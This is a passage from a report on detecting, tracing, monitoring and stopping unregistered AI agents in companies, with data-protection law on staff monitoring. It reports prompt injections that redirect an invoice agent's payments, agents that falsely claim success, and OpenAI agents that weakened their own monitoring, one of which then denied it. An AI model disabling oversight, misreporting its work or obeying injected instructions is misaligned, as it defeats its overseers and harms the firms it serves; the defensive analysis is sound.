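The investigator could also ask the agent why it changed the account number. The model would generate its answer like any other text, so the answer could sound convincing without describing what produced the tool call. If the email were no longer in the model's input, the answer would be a guess. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, which is more useful than a later explanation but can still omit the deciding factor. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. Companies should therefore keep traces and monitoring settings where the agents' accounts can't change them.

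The team can test whether the attacker's lines caused the model to request the change, which gives better evidence than an explanation does. With the tools disconnected, the team can send the model the same input ten times with those lines and ten times without them. If the model requests the change in nine of the first ten runs and none of the others, the lines almost certainly caused it. This works only if the team has the full input and the same version of the model.

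An agent's report that it has finished also needs checking. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that claimed success after failing. A simple text classifier that flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs found 72% of these cases, while the best language model judge found 13% when flagging the same share of runs. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

### Tracing agents that record nothing

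Most shadow agents won't have tracing built in, but researchers have developed tools that trace agents from the operating system. These tools use eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the system's kernel. They read messages to the model before encryption and replies after decryption, and record which programs, files and connections the agent uses.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links a model's response to later actions in three ways. It looks for programs that the agent started, actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and file names or commands that appear in both the response and the action. A second language model then reviews the combined record. In one test, a web page tricked a coding agent into sending a password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the reviewing model identified the attack.

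This method loses track of jobs that run after the agent has exited. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces these jobs by attaching a label for the model interaction to every file and connection the agent touches. If the agent writes a script and schedules it for the next hour, the label passes from the file to whatever program later runs it, so an investigator can trace the job back to the original request.

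Both teams measured how much longer Claude Code took to finish three programming tasks:

| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The delays are small, but Zheng and colleagues averaged only three runs per task, and Bao and colleagues only five. Neither team measured how often its tool misses an action or links it to the wrong request. Bao and colleagues warn that labels could spread too widely, which would attribute unrelated events to an agent.

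On a machine with such a tool, the security team could read the model's request to change the account number even though the analyst had never added tracing. But both research teams tested their tools on Linux, so companies may find them easier to use on servers than on office laptops. The tools also expose all the text the agent reads, which privacy law may restrict.

### Choosing a response

Once a monitor detects an action, the company's response depends on how much damage the action could do and whether anyone could undo it in time.

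| Response | When it fits | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Routine reads and small changes that are easy to undo | Looking up a supplier |
| Alert someone | Unusual activity that can wait for review | Entering 40 invoices in a morning instead of four |
| Ask first | Actions that are sometimes right but costly when wrong | Entering an invoice above £10,000 |
| Block it | Actions outside the agent's purpose | Changing a supplier's account number |
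| Revoke its access | Signs that someone else controls the agent or has its credentials | Its token appears on an unfamiliar computer |

If the agent changes an account number on Tuesday, someone can reverse it in seconds, but after Friday's payment run the money is gone. An alert would be enough if somebody always read it before Friday. Since the agent never needs to change account numbers, blocking such changes is safer and doesn't interfere with its work.

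Chan and colleagues suggest pausing an agent that attempts something unusually consequential, such as a large transaction, until its user confirms the action. They compare this to a bank suspending an account when it suspects fraud. Revoking all access is more disruptive because it also stops the agent's legitimate work. Revocation makes sense when the company can no longer trust any of the agent's requests, or when the agent keeps attempting actions that are blocked.

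### How many alerts people can read

Suppose a company has 200 agents, each taking 500 actions a day, which makes 100,000 actions. Ten of them are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, which sounds excellent. On an average day it raises

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alerts and

0.005 × 99,990 ≈ 500 false ones.

Only 9.5 of about 510 alerts, or 1.9%, are true. If each takes five minutes to check, the company needs more than five people to spend a total of about 42 hours a day on nothing else. After several dozen false alarms in a row, these people may start dismissing alerts without reading them properly.

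Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one true alert every two days and barely change the workload. The number of false alarms depends on the false-alarm rate and on how many harmless actions the monitor checks.

The company could alert people only about high-risk actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Suppose there are 2,000 of these a day, including eight of the ten harmful actions. With the same error rates, the monitor raises about 18 alerts, of which 7.6 are true. Checking them takes an hour and a half, but nobody gets an alert about the other two harmful actions.

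A second option is an automated reviewer that checks each alert before a person does. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a language model in a similar role. The model recognised 54.8% of failures and raised false alarms in 5.2% of other cases. If it did equally well on the company's 510 alerts, it would pass on about 5 true alerts and 26 false ones.

| Arrangement | Alerts a day | Share that are true | Checking time | Harmful actions missed |
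|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on every action | 510 | 1.9% | 42 hours | 0.5 |
| High-risk actions only | 18 | 43% | 1.5 hours | 2.4 |
| Every action, with a second reviewer | 31 | 17% | 2.6 hours | 4.8 |

The second reviewer, a language model, discards almost half of the true alerts. It would be more useful for ranking alerts, so that people read those most likely to be true first. Dubey's results also support keeping the output of the first monitor, which is statistical, because the two made different mistakes. The language model recognised every case in which an agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those in which the agent had received corrupted information, all of which the statistical monitor caught.

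This table overstates the benefit of monitoring only high-risk actions, the option with the best results. The false-alarm rate will probably rise, because harmless payments are harder than harmless searches to tell apart from harmful payments. If it rose to 5%, the monitor would raise about 107 alerts a day, of which 7% would be true, and checking them would take nine hours.

### Recent tests of monitors

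Tests by Kekatos and colleagues show how large the false-alarm problem can be. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which some agents encounter prompt injections. Their monitor applied five general rules that required approval before any action that deleted something, disabled a protection, spent money, sent data out or changed a device or setting.

The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 ordinary runs. On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor flagged every action of these kinds, including the bill payments that banking agents routinely make. Companies that record approvals should get fewer false alarms.

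In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule flagged something before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, the only warning came at that call, and the warning would help only if the monitor could hold the call while checking it.

Kekatos and colleagues then tried a more specific rule, which flagged a payment only if the recipient was absent from earlier account data. They give the example of two runs in which an agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the honest run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the recipient's account appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, the inbox holds an attacker's instruction to pay, and the recipient's account appears only in that email.

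| Rule for banking tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The last column is based on only 25 ordinary runs. But across recordings from all the models, 75 of 700 ordinary banking runs changed from flagged to unflagged, and none changed from unflagged to flagged. The same rule would catch the false invoice, because the number ending in 9032 appears only in the email. It would also flag a supplier that really had changed banks, so someone would still have to phone the supplier to check.

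A monitor without a rule of this kind can easily miss the change. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put errors into tool calls but kept the format valid. The monitor's first check reacted in 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of the unaltered ones, so it was useless for detecting these errors. The altered calls ran normally, as the invoice agent's update did.

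Dubey tested monitors on 2,823 agent runs, looking mostly for malfunctions such as endless loops and repeated tool errors. The main monitor, a statistical one, learned what healthy runs look like and took less than a millisecond per step to collect the data and score it. Simple fixed checks worked better where they applied. One recalculated an agent's stated total from the results its tools had returned. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% with a false-alarm rate of 17%. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised detection to 96%. A later test on new runs gave similar results, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. The combined 127 healthy runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

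The statistical monitor also needed separate training for each model. When Dubey trained it on one model's runs and used it on another's, its scores were no better than chance and it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. A company that uses such a monitor should retrain it whenever the model changes, which is another reason to record the model's version in the registry.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

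OpenAI uses one of its language models to review the work of its internal coding agents, including their tool calls and written reasoning. The system checked tens of millions of records in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the monitor. Outside of tests, no conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

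This works out at about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. That is an alert rate below 0.01%, compared with 0.5% in the example above. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees may also have missed some problems.

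The checks run after the agent has acted, though OpenAI hopes to make them fast enough to run beforehand. Most employers can see less than OpenAI, which runs both the agents and the model and can read everything that passes between them.

### Stopping an agent

The invoice agent finishes in 40 seconds, so nobody could read an alert and stop it in time. A person can prevent only what comes afterward, such as tomorrow's run or Friday's payment. A person can realistically stop an agent midway if it works for hours, but doing so takes more than closing a program.

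Even after the login service revokes an agent's token, a system that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires. An agent that makes a call every two seconds could make 1,800 more calls with a token that has an hour left, but only 150 with one that has five minutes left. The team also has to revoke any longer-lived credential that the agent can use to get new tokens. If all of the agent's calls go through a gateway, suspending the agent there is faster.

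Sub-agents may keep working after the main agent stops, especially if they have their own credentials. Chan and colleagues note that stopping an agent may require stopping its sub-agents too, and that there is no established way to tell when an agent has created one. If every handover appears in a trace, the team can list all the agents that share the trace identifier and suspend each one.

Queued work can continue when no agent is running. An agent may have scheduled a script, placed messages in an outbox or entered data that another system will use later. The false account number, for example, causes harm only when Friday's payment run uses it.

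If the false account number came to light on Wednesday, the team would need to:

1. Suspend agent-0147 in the registry and at the gateway, then revoke its tokens and disable its database account.
2. End any running copies and sub-agents, and turn off the 9:10 schedule.
3. Hold payments to the supplier.
4. Save the trace, then use it to list every change that the agent made.
5. Restore the old account number after confirming it with the supplier by phone, and cancel the false invoice.
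6. Check the agent's earlier runs for similar emails.

The order matters because an agent that was still running could change the account number again after the team restored it. Restoring a whole database from Monday's backup would be worse, because it would erase two days of legitimate work. A record of each field before and after the agent's change lets the team reverse only the harmful changes and check whether anyone has edited the same fields since.

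Software can reverse some errors automatically. Dubey took each flagged run back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then let it continue from there. This repaired 45% of failures, compared with 16% in a control that sampled the model's output again. The share of successful tasks rose from 52% to 73%. The correction happened before the agent delivered its answer. Rolling back a run can't recall an email, recover a payment or take back a customer list shared with an outsider, so companies should block such actions or require approval before the agent takes them.

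## Ownership, incentives and cost inside the organisation

The controls that would stop a false invoice create routine work for several people. The head of accounts has to answer approval requests, the owner of the finance database has to narrow a permission, and somebody has to pay for their time. If nobody is assigned this work, the registry goes out of date and agents keep permissions they no longer need.

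### Who decides about an agent

At least five parts of the company have a say in the invoice agent, and something can still be missed even if each does its job properly. The accounts department wants the work done, IT runs the database, and the security team investigates attacks. Data protection staff decide where suppliers' bank details may go, and lawyers check the contract with the model provider.

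Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian water, energy and communications operators. One interviewee described employees who used approved technology on data they were allowed to see, but in ways that nobody had assessed. The people who approved the technology and those who approved access to the data had not considered the two together.

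Many organisations have not settled who is accountable for AI security risk, according to an Okta poll described in IT Brief Australia's *AI security gaps expose 'shadow AI' risk in Australia* (2026). Okta, which sells identity software, polled executives at its own events in Sydney and Melbourne, so the respondents may not be typical.

A committee of all five departments would be slow and would leave nobody in particular to answer for a mistake. It is better to give each decision to a named person or team:

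| Decision about the invoice agent | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What it is for, and whether the company still needs it | Head of accounts |
| What it may read and change in the finance database | The database's owner in IT |
| Whether suppliers' bank details may go to the model provider | Data protection and legal staff |
| Whether to suspend it in an emergency | Security team, without asking first |
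| Whether to restart it | Head of accounts and security team together |

The analyst remains the agent's registered owner and keeps it running day to day. The head of accounts is accountable for it because she controls the department's budget and the analyst's time.

### Gains in one department, losses in another

Suppose, using invented figures, that the invoice agent saves the accounts department £3,000 of staff time a year, but its permission to change bank details creates a 1% yearly chance of a £500,000 fraud. The expected loss of £5,000 a year exceeds the saving, so the company would be better off without the agent in this form. But if only a tenth of any loss came out of the accounts department's budget, the department would weigh £3,000 against £500 and keep the agent.

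More generally, let *b* be the department's yearly benefit, *L* the company's expected loss and *s* the share of the loss that the department bears. The department wants the agent whenever

*b* > *sL*,

but the company gains only when *b* > *L*.

Security teams have the opposite incentive. If the company removes the agent's permission to change bank details and the chance of fraud falls to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to £500 and the agent is worth having. But a security team whose managers judge it only by the number of incidents still has a reason to refuse it.

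In interviews about cloud computing cited by Klotz and colleagues, all ten IT managers but only four of ten business managers raised security threats. The sample is small, but the result fits this account of their incentives. Senior managers can unintentionally widen the difference. Several of the Australian interviewees described leaders whose enthusiasm for AI encouraged staff to experiment before any rules existed.

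Some of the operators allow exceptions if the person requesting one signs a formal acceptance of the risk. Signing makes a manager think about the risk, but it doesn't give the accounts department money to cover a loss, such as a £500,000 fraud.

A company could also charge departments for unmanaged agents. The charge has to reward honesty. If registering an agent costs a department *f*, and the company charges *F* for each unregistered agent it finds, registration is cheaper only when

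*f* < *pF*,

where *p* is the chance of discovery. With a 20% chance and a £1,000 charge, registration has to cost less than £200, including the time spent on forms. The simplest solution is to make registration free and charge for risky permissions that a department declines to give up. Charging does not appear among the governance measures that Klotz and colleagues catalogue or the controls that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe, so neither study shows whether it works.

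### When review takes longer than building

A developer can add a new model to a program with a single request to the model's provider, as Bandara and colleagues point out, while a manual review involves forms, meetings and a queue. Some Australian operators plan their spending in four- or five-year cycles, and one interviewee said that a company on a five-year cycle could not move fast enough to use an emerging technology. Klotz and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale in companies that required extensive documentation even for small pilot projects.

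Some organisations also now build software instead of buying it. According to a press report cited by Canale and Soulis, almost one in three respondents to a 2026 McKinsey survey worked for an organisation that had decided not to buy software because coding agents could build the equivalent in-house. Each such decision removes a purchase that the IT department might have noticed.

A review queue can grow quickly. Suppose departments submit 60 agents a month, each review takes six hours, and the reviewers have a total of 240 hours a month. They finish 40 reviews a month, so the backlog grows by 20. After six months, 120 agents are waiting, and a new request takes about three months to reach the front, which is longer than most people will wait for something they built in an afternoon.

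Quick approval for low-risk agents would help a great deal. If 42 of the 60 requests qualify and take half an hour each, and the other 18 still take six hours, the total is

42 × 0.5 + 18 × 6 = 129 hours,

which leaves the reviewers with time to spare.

A risky agent could get the quick review. The analyst would honestly have described her agent as a script that records invoices, which sounds harmless, but the key she copied could also change bank details. The test should therefore depend on what the agent can do. A reasonable low-risk category might include agents that read only their owner's files, use the company's model account, can't send anything outside the company and expire after 90 days. If the login service issues only those permissions, a mistaken description does little harm.

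Some of the operators offer a secure "sandpit" where staff can start experimenting before a full review. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues did not measure whether the sandpits shortened the wait or reduced unapproved use.

### The cost of looking after agents

If each of a company's 200 agents needs six hours of review at the start and an hour each quarter, reviews alone take 2,000 hours in the first year, slightly more than one full-time job. An agent that saves its owner ten minutes on each of 220 working days saves about 37 hours a year, which easily justifies its ten hours of review. An agent that saves an hour a month saves only 12 hours a year, which barely justifies the review and is a good reason to retire it.

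These figures exclude licences, the gateway and the time spent on alerts. One Australian operator's data-loss prevention software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Checking them would take about 108 hours at five minutes each.

The number of IT staff per user varies widely between companies. *Exploring the Shadows* (Györy, Cleven and colleagues, 2012) studied ten Swiss and German organisations. One bank had 2,500 IT staff for 22,000 users, or about one for every nine, while a car company had one for every 80. The bank could review each agent individually, but the car company would have to rely on automatic limits and reserve human review for agents that can make payments, delete records or contact outsiders.

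Shortages of money and skills are hard to separate. Some interviewees at the Australian operators said their organisations lacked AI expertise and relied on consultants, and one said cost was holding back an approved tool. Only 7% of the publications that Klotz and colleagues reviewed mention shortages of skills or staff in the IT department, far fewer than mention poor communication or inadequate systems. A bigger budget would therefore not remove most of the reasons people bypass IT.

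Technical skill doesn't guarantee compliance either. Interviewees described system administrators who could install anything and set up AI tools without asking. Their agents could do the most damage, so a company with little money for training and checks should start with these administrators.

### Why staff hide what they use

A 2025 study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI, and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Canale and Soulis, who cite the study, add that 58% regularly used AI at work. Free public tools (70%) were much more common than employer-provided tools (42%).

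If the 44% and the 61% describe the same group of employees, at least 17% hid their use without admitting to breaching policy. Fear of punishment can't easily explain why they hid it. Some may have worried that colleagues would think less of their work, or that a manager would notice the time they saved and give them more to do.

In an amnesty, a company promises not to punish people who declare their agents by a certain date. This removes one reason to keep quiet, but people would also want to know whether they could keep their agents. The company should therefore promise to leave declared agents running during the review unless they pose an immediate danger. It shouldn't promise to ignore deliberate theft or a data breach that the law requires it to report. Regular amnesties would give people a reason to wait for the next one.

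Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues do not describe an amnesty at any of the 27 operators. The closest idea in the review by Klotz and colleagues is that employees may come forward if the IT department offers to support their systems. Offering support makes sense for agents too, because employees find help with fixing a script more attractive than forgiveness.

Concealment also makes managers' estimates unreliable. The review contains an introductory remark, citing a trade article, that chief information officers vastly underestimate shadow IT. Canale and Soulis quote this remark as the review's own conclusion. Györy and colleagues cite a 2011 survey by the research firm IDC, in which IT departments misjudged by nearly half how many employees used consumer devices for work.

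In the Australian interviews, people at almost every operator described unapproved AI as widespread, yet they reported no unapproved agents. In the survey for Token Security, by contrast, 82% of respondents had discovered unknown agents or workflows. The operators are tightly regulated and may have fewer unapproved agents, and the survey also counted ordinary automations. But senior managers are also unlikely to know about a script on an analyst's laptop. One interviewee said that staff had built their own AI search systems, which IT learned about only when the builders wanted to share them.

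### Agents whose owners have left

If 15% of agent owners leave or change jobs each year, a company with 200 agents will have 30 without their original owner after one year and more than 50 after two. The agents keep running after their owners go, and any that were never formally introduced are unlikely to be formally retired. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the resulting accumulation "retirement debt".

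Shadow IT had the same weakness long before agents. Klotz and colleagues found dependence on one or a few employees, often with poor documentation, in 15% of the publications they reviewed. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) profiles 27 shadow systems, based on 35 interviews. In one IT services firm, the sales staff relied on a customer database that one employee in their department administered on a local server. Fürstenau and colleagues point out that even clear documentation only partly makes up for losing such an employee.

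The personnel department usually knows first that someone is leaving, so its system should notify the registry. The agent then passes to the deputy, who has perhaps 30 days to accept it, find another owner or shut it down. Disabling all the leaver's accounts on the last day would be safer for the company's data, but it could stop supplier payments without warning.

The deputy has to be able to do the job. Once a year, the head of accounts could ask someone other than the analyst to pause the invoice agent, enter a day's invoices by hand and start it again. If nobody else can, the company depends on the analyst more than the registry suggests.

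### The case for a ban

A ban on unapproved agents is easy for staff to understand, costs almost nothing to announce, and gives the company clear grounds to act. Klotz and colleagues consider a complete ban on shadow IT unreasonable in general, because it gives up useful innovations and discourages staff, but they accept that a strict ban may make sense for critical processes and highly regulated businesses.

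Only one of the 27 Australian operators reported no unapproved AI use, and its interviewee attributed this to early, comprehensive blocking. This is the operator's own account. Its staff may have stopped using public AI tools, or they may have moved to their own phones, as interviewees at other operators feared. An Okta executive quoted by CIO Dive argues that bans can increase unapproved use, although Okta sells an alternative to bans.

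Canale and Soulis support their case against prohibition with a model from *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026). The model has five levels of control, starting with prohibition, and counts how many of seven kinds of security tool a company uses at each level. The seven include data-loss prevention, cloud access brokers and web gateways that can block sites. A company that uses *k* of the seven has a technical coverage of *T* = *k*/7.

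Published frameworks for managing AI risk assume that the organisation owns the AI. Bello and Hastings therefore calculate a "framework gap", the share of protection that a company can't enforce when employees use personal accounts:

*G* = *G*₀(1 − 0.9*T*), where *G*₀ = 1 − 0.25*c*.

Here *c* is the share of risks that the frameworks cover on paper, about 0.92. The 0.25 is an assumption that a company can enforce only a quarter of that coverage when the accounts belong to employees. This gives a starting gap of about 0.77. The formula then produces these values:

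| Level | Tools in use (of 7) | Framework gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 0 | 0.77 |
| Awareness | 1 | 0.67 |
| Guardrails | 3 | 0.47 |
| Integrated | 6 | 0.18 |
| Optimised | 7 | 0.08 |

Prohibition scores 0.77 because Bello and Hastings define it as a written ban with no security tools behind it. That sets *T* to zero, so the gap equals its starting value. The finding that prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline is therefore built into the model. The model's estimate of data theft has the same limitation, because only security tools lower it.

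The formula also has no term for whether the company allows AI or how employees respond to a ban. A company that used all seven tools would score 0.08 whether it banned AI or allowed it. A company that banned AI but used only a web gateway would score 0.67.

Bello and Hastings varied the 0.25 between 0.15 and 0.40 and found that the gap always shrank from each level to the next. They acknowledge that the formula guarantees this. They describe the model as directional, not empirical, and propose testing it next in a laboratory with simulated employees. The model also covers personal chatbot accounts, not agents. It supports a reasonable argument against relying on a written policy alone, but it can't show whether an enforced ban works.

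In one incident that Bello and Hastings discuss, an employee of a US community bank uploaded customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application from a personal device and account. The bank disclosed this to the US securities regulator in May 2026, then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. A block on the bank's own network might not have stopped someone using a personal device, but tighter access could have helped if it had kept the employee from copying the data.

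Narrow bans are easier to enforce. All the Australian operators blocked the Chinese AI service DeepSeek, following government advice. Some also switched off risky features, such as agent functions, in products they otherwise allowed. For agents, the most useful ban is often on a particular permission. For example, the finance database can enforce a rule that no agent may change a supplier's bank details, even if the security team doesn't know about the agent.

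### Approved platforms and default registration

Many of the Australian operators introduced an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, to draw people away from public ones. Some waited until it was available before blocking the alternatives. This order makes sense because people still have the same work to do after a ban. Interviewees believed that approved tools reduced unapproved use but said it continued, especially where the approved tool lacked a feature. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues collected these opinions but did not measure use before and after the approved tools were introduced.

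Klotz and colleagues cite a study in which people who used shadow systems and people who did not rated the official system equally useful. The researchers concluded that improving the official system would probably not stop shadow use. This doesn't show that approved agent platforms will fail, but even if thousands of people have signed in to one, a company shouldn't assume that unapproved agents have disappeared.

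An approved platform has a further advantage if it registers each agent automatically. The analyst could build her invoice agent there, and it would get a registry entry, an account and an expiry date without her filling in a form. Registering an agent would then take less effort than avoiding registration, which is a stronger incentive than a reminder from the security team. The platform should ask for the agent's purpose when the agent first needs access to company data, because anyone who wants that access has a reason to answer.

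Interviewees complained that suppliers switched on AI features in approved products before anyone had assessed them. If a supplier adds agents to an office suite this way, the company may gain hundreds of registered agents that nobody has reviewed. New agent features should be off by default until someone has agreed to be responsible for them.

Neither Klotz and colleagues nor Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues report a test of automatic registration. A company could test it by introducing it in half its departments, searching all departments for unregistered agents six months later and comparing the two halves. The same design would work for quick approval or an amnesty.

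### One authority, common rules or local control

Companies disagree about how much of this work to centralise. Györy and colleagues found three approaches to shadow IT, which they call IT-control, user-oriented and user-driven. Roughly, the IT department restricts what people use in the first, adapts its services to them in the second and makes use of what they build in the third. An organisation's choice depended on its business or IT strategy. The research was done partly in the interest of Salesforce, which sells cloud software and could benefit if departments had more freedom to choose their own software.

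Their opening example is Napa County, California, where government employees insisted on using their own phones and tablets for work. The county's security chief could ban the devices or make them comply with the regulations. He chose to install software that gave them secure access to county systems. The software's supplier reported higher productivity and lower costs, but this is weak evidence because it comes from the supplier.

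**A single central authority** is most useful when a problem affects the whole organisation at once. After the malicious LiteLLM release, for example, a central team could have found every affected agent and replaced the keys in an afternoon, while 20 departments might each have responded differently. Central control also prevents departments from paying for the same thing several times. Duplication and other inefficiencies appear in 26% of the publications that Klotz and colleagues reviewed. Someone also has to maintain the company's own list of agents, because suppliers' registries don't combine easily.

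Central oversight of agents could concentrate power as well as cause delay. Chan and colleagues warn that companies providing access to AI agents could hold substantial power, and that a single provider could gain influence over areas that different regulators oversee. They also discuss how visibility measures could themselves concentrate power. Inside a company, a team that approves every agent, reads every trace and can stop any task would have considerable power over other departments' work. Even if the team never misused that power, departments might avoid the official route to keep their plans private.

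Chan and colleagues suggest that tool providers could refuse unidentified agents, and that providers of computing power could help oversee large deployments that no central deployer runs. A company can divide control similarly. The team that runs its servers can watch for large unregistered workloads, and the owner of each application can refuse unregistered agents. The owner of the finance database could then control what the invoice agent does there without seeing the analyst's mail. The server team would miss an agent running on a laptop, but that agent would still need access to the database.

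**Business-managed agents** are run by people who know the work. The accounts department knows to phone a supplier about a change of bank details, whereas a central reviewer might see an ordinary update. Klotz and colleagues also cite research in which people performed better with applications they had developed themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that rules relying on a single control point will struggle to keep up, because employees create agents in so many places. But the accounts department also has the strongest reason to overlook the risk, and it may have nobody who understands access tokens.

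**Common minimum rules with local control** would let IT and business units each do what they know best. One Australian interviewee called this "freedom within boundaries". Klotz and colleagues found that shared responsibility is also the arrangement discussed most often, appearing in 21% of publications, compared with 16% for management by IT and 11% for management by the business. These figures don't show how well each arrangement works. In a shared arrangement, IT typically provides a platform, manages the risks and supports the people who build on it, while the business unit decides what the system should do.

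The main weakness is that the list of minimum rules tends to grow. A short list is easier to defend: every agent has an owner, its own identity, a registry entry, a log its owner can't alter, and a way for the security team to stop it. Departments can decide the rest for agents that affect only their own work.

The 27 shadow systems had different outcomes, which suggests that no single arrangement will suit every agent. Fürstenau and colleagues attribute decisions to end a system to a combination of technical weaknesses, such as an outdated foundation, and social ones, such as dependence on one employee. Whether IT or the business managed a surviving system depended on conditions such as how widely people used it, how important its task was, how strict the company's IT policies were, and whether the business unit and IT trusted each other. These findings come from interviews about conventional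 systems that companies had already found, so they can't predict what will happen to a particular agent.

The invoice agent serves only the accounts department and depends on that department's knowledge, so accounts can manage it under the common rules. If other departments started using it, or if it gained the power to make payments, IT should take over its operation while the head of accounts kept control of its purpose. That handover would be much easier if IT had helped the analyst with her script from the start.

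## Privacy and employment law on monitoring staff and their agents

The invoice agent runs on the analyst's laptop at 9:10 if the laptop is on. A log of its runs shows which mornings she started late and which days she was away, even though nobody meant to record her attendance. Hourly scans for agents reveal more. At eight scans a day over 220 working days, a company collects up to 1,760 time-stamped findings a year about each employee who keeps an agent open. Canale and Soulis warn that such findings together form a timeline of when a person works with an agent.

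The timeline can also be wrong. When Canale and Soulis scanned their own computer with administrator rights, their detector reported a Claude Desktop background service as active. That service runs whether or not anyone uses the application, which had last run 18 days earlier.

Prompts can reveal private matters as well as working hours. An employee may ask an assistant to move meetings around a hospital appointment or help word a complaint about her manager. An agent that reads a mailbox also copies other people's messages into its prompts, though those people never chose to use the agent.

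### Duties under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. France's highest court for employment disputes, the Cour de cassation, held in its *Arrêt du 9 avril 2025* (2025) that this includes an internal network address that leads to an employee. A log that omits an employee's name can therefore still fall under the GDPR. Canale and Soulis advise treating even a list of tools found on each laptop as personal data, because a laptop usually belongs to one person.

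A monitoring project first needs a legal basis under Article 6. Employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so the EU's data protection authorities considered consent very unlikely to be valid unless staff could refuse without adverse consequences, according to the Article 29 Working Party's *Traitement des données à caractère personnel sur le lieu de travail* (2018). The usual basis is the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems, under Article 6(1)(f). The monitoring must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the employer must have no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks.

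Legitimate interest alone doesn't justify processing information about health, religion or trade union membership, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects separately. A system that stores every prompt will eventually store some of this information.

Article 5(1)(c) also requires data minimisation, which limits the data to what is necessary for the purpose. *Les outils informatiques au travail* (2018), guidance from the French data protection authority, CNIL, calls it excessive for an employer to receive an automatic copy of every message its employees write or receive. It also treats software that records everything done on a computer as unlawful unless there is an exceptional security need. The guidance concerns email and keyloggers, but permanently storing every prompt raises much the same objection.

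Article 13 requires the company to tell staff, when it collects the data, the purpose, the legal basis, who receives the data, how long the company keeps it, and what rights they have. A pop-up notice from detection software helps, but it doesn't replace this general information, and staff don't give consent by ticking its box.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must examine whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis say that a company should assume it needs an assessment for a sensor that runs hourly on every laptop. It makes sense to assess the scanner, gateway and traces together because they reveal more in combination.

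Article 5(1)(e) forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary but doesn't specify a period. CNIL's *Les durées de conservation des données à caractère personnel* (2026) recommends six months to a year for records of workers' actions that a company keeps to detect intrusions and audit security. If the company detects an incident, it can extract the relevant records and keep them separately until any proceedings end. The 2018 guidance set a six-month limit for connection logs, so older company policies may still use that figure.

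The company also has to decide who may read the records. CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021) recommends storing logs apart from the main system and giving access only to people who strictly need it. The security team might need the invoice agent's log, but the head of accounts does not need it to check when the analyst starts work.

Employees also have a right of access under Article 15. In June 2025 the Cour de cassation ruled that an employee could obtain the work emails he had sent or received, including their content, times and recipients, unless disclosure would harm other people's rights. According to *Courriels professionnels*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, this was the employment chamber's first decision on the right of access. If courts treat prompts the same way, an employer that logs every prompt would have to check them for other people's information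 before handing them over. An employee who writes 40 prompts a day produces 8,800 in a working year.

### Using a security log against an employee

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR restricts how a company can use data for purposes incompatible with the one it collected the data for. A log kept for security can therefore fail as evidence in a dismissal.

In April 2025, the Cour de cassation ruled on the case of a branch manager dismissed in 2019. His employer accused him of deleting company files and forwarding work documents to his private mailbox, based on matches between log files and messages sent from his computer's network address. The court held that the evidence was unlawful because the employer had used the data to check his individual activity without his consent, and had collected it for a different purpose. The court sent the case back to a different appeal court.

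CMS's *Exploitation du fichier de journalisation informatique à des fins probatoires* calls the decision odd and its scope uncertain, partly because the GDPR doesn't normally require an employee's consent. In similar cases, French courts have asked whether the employer informed staff and consulted the works council. A judge can also weigh the employer's need for unlawful evidence against the employee's rights, but this employer had argued only that its evidence was lawful. The court did not publish the decision in its official bulletin, which suggests it did not intend to set a new general rule.

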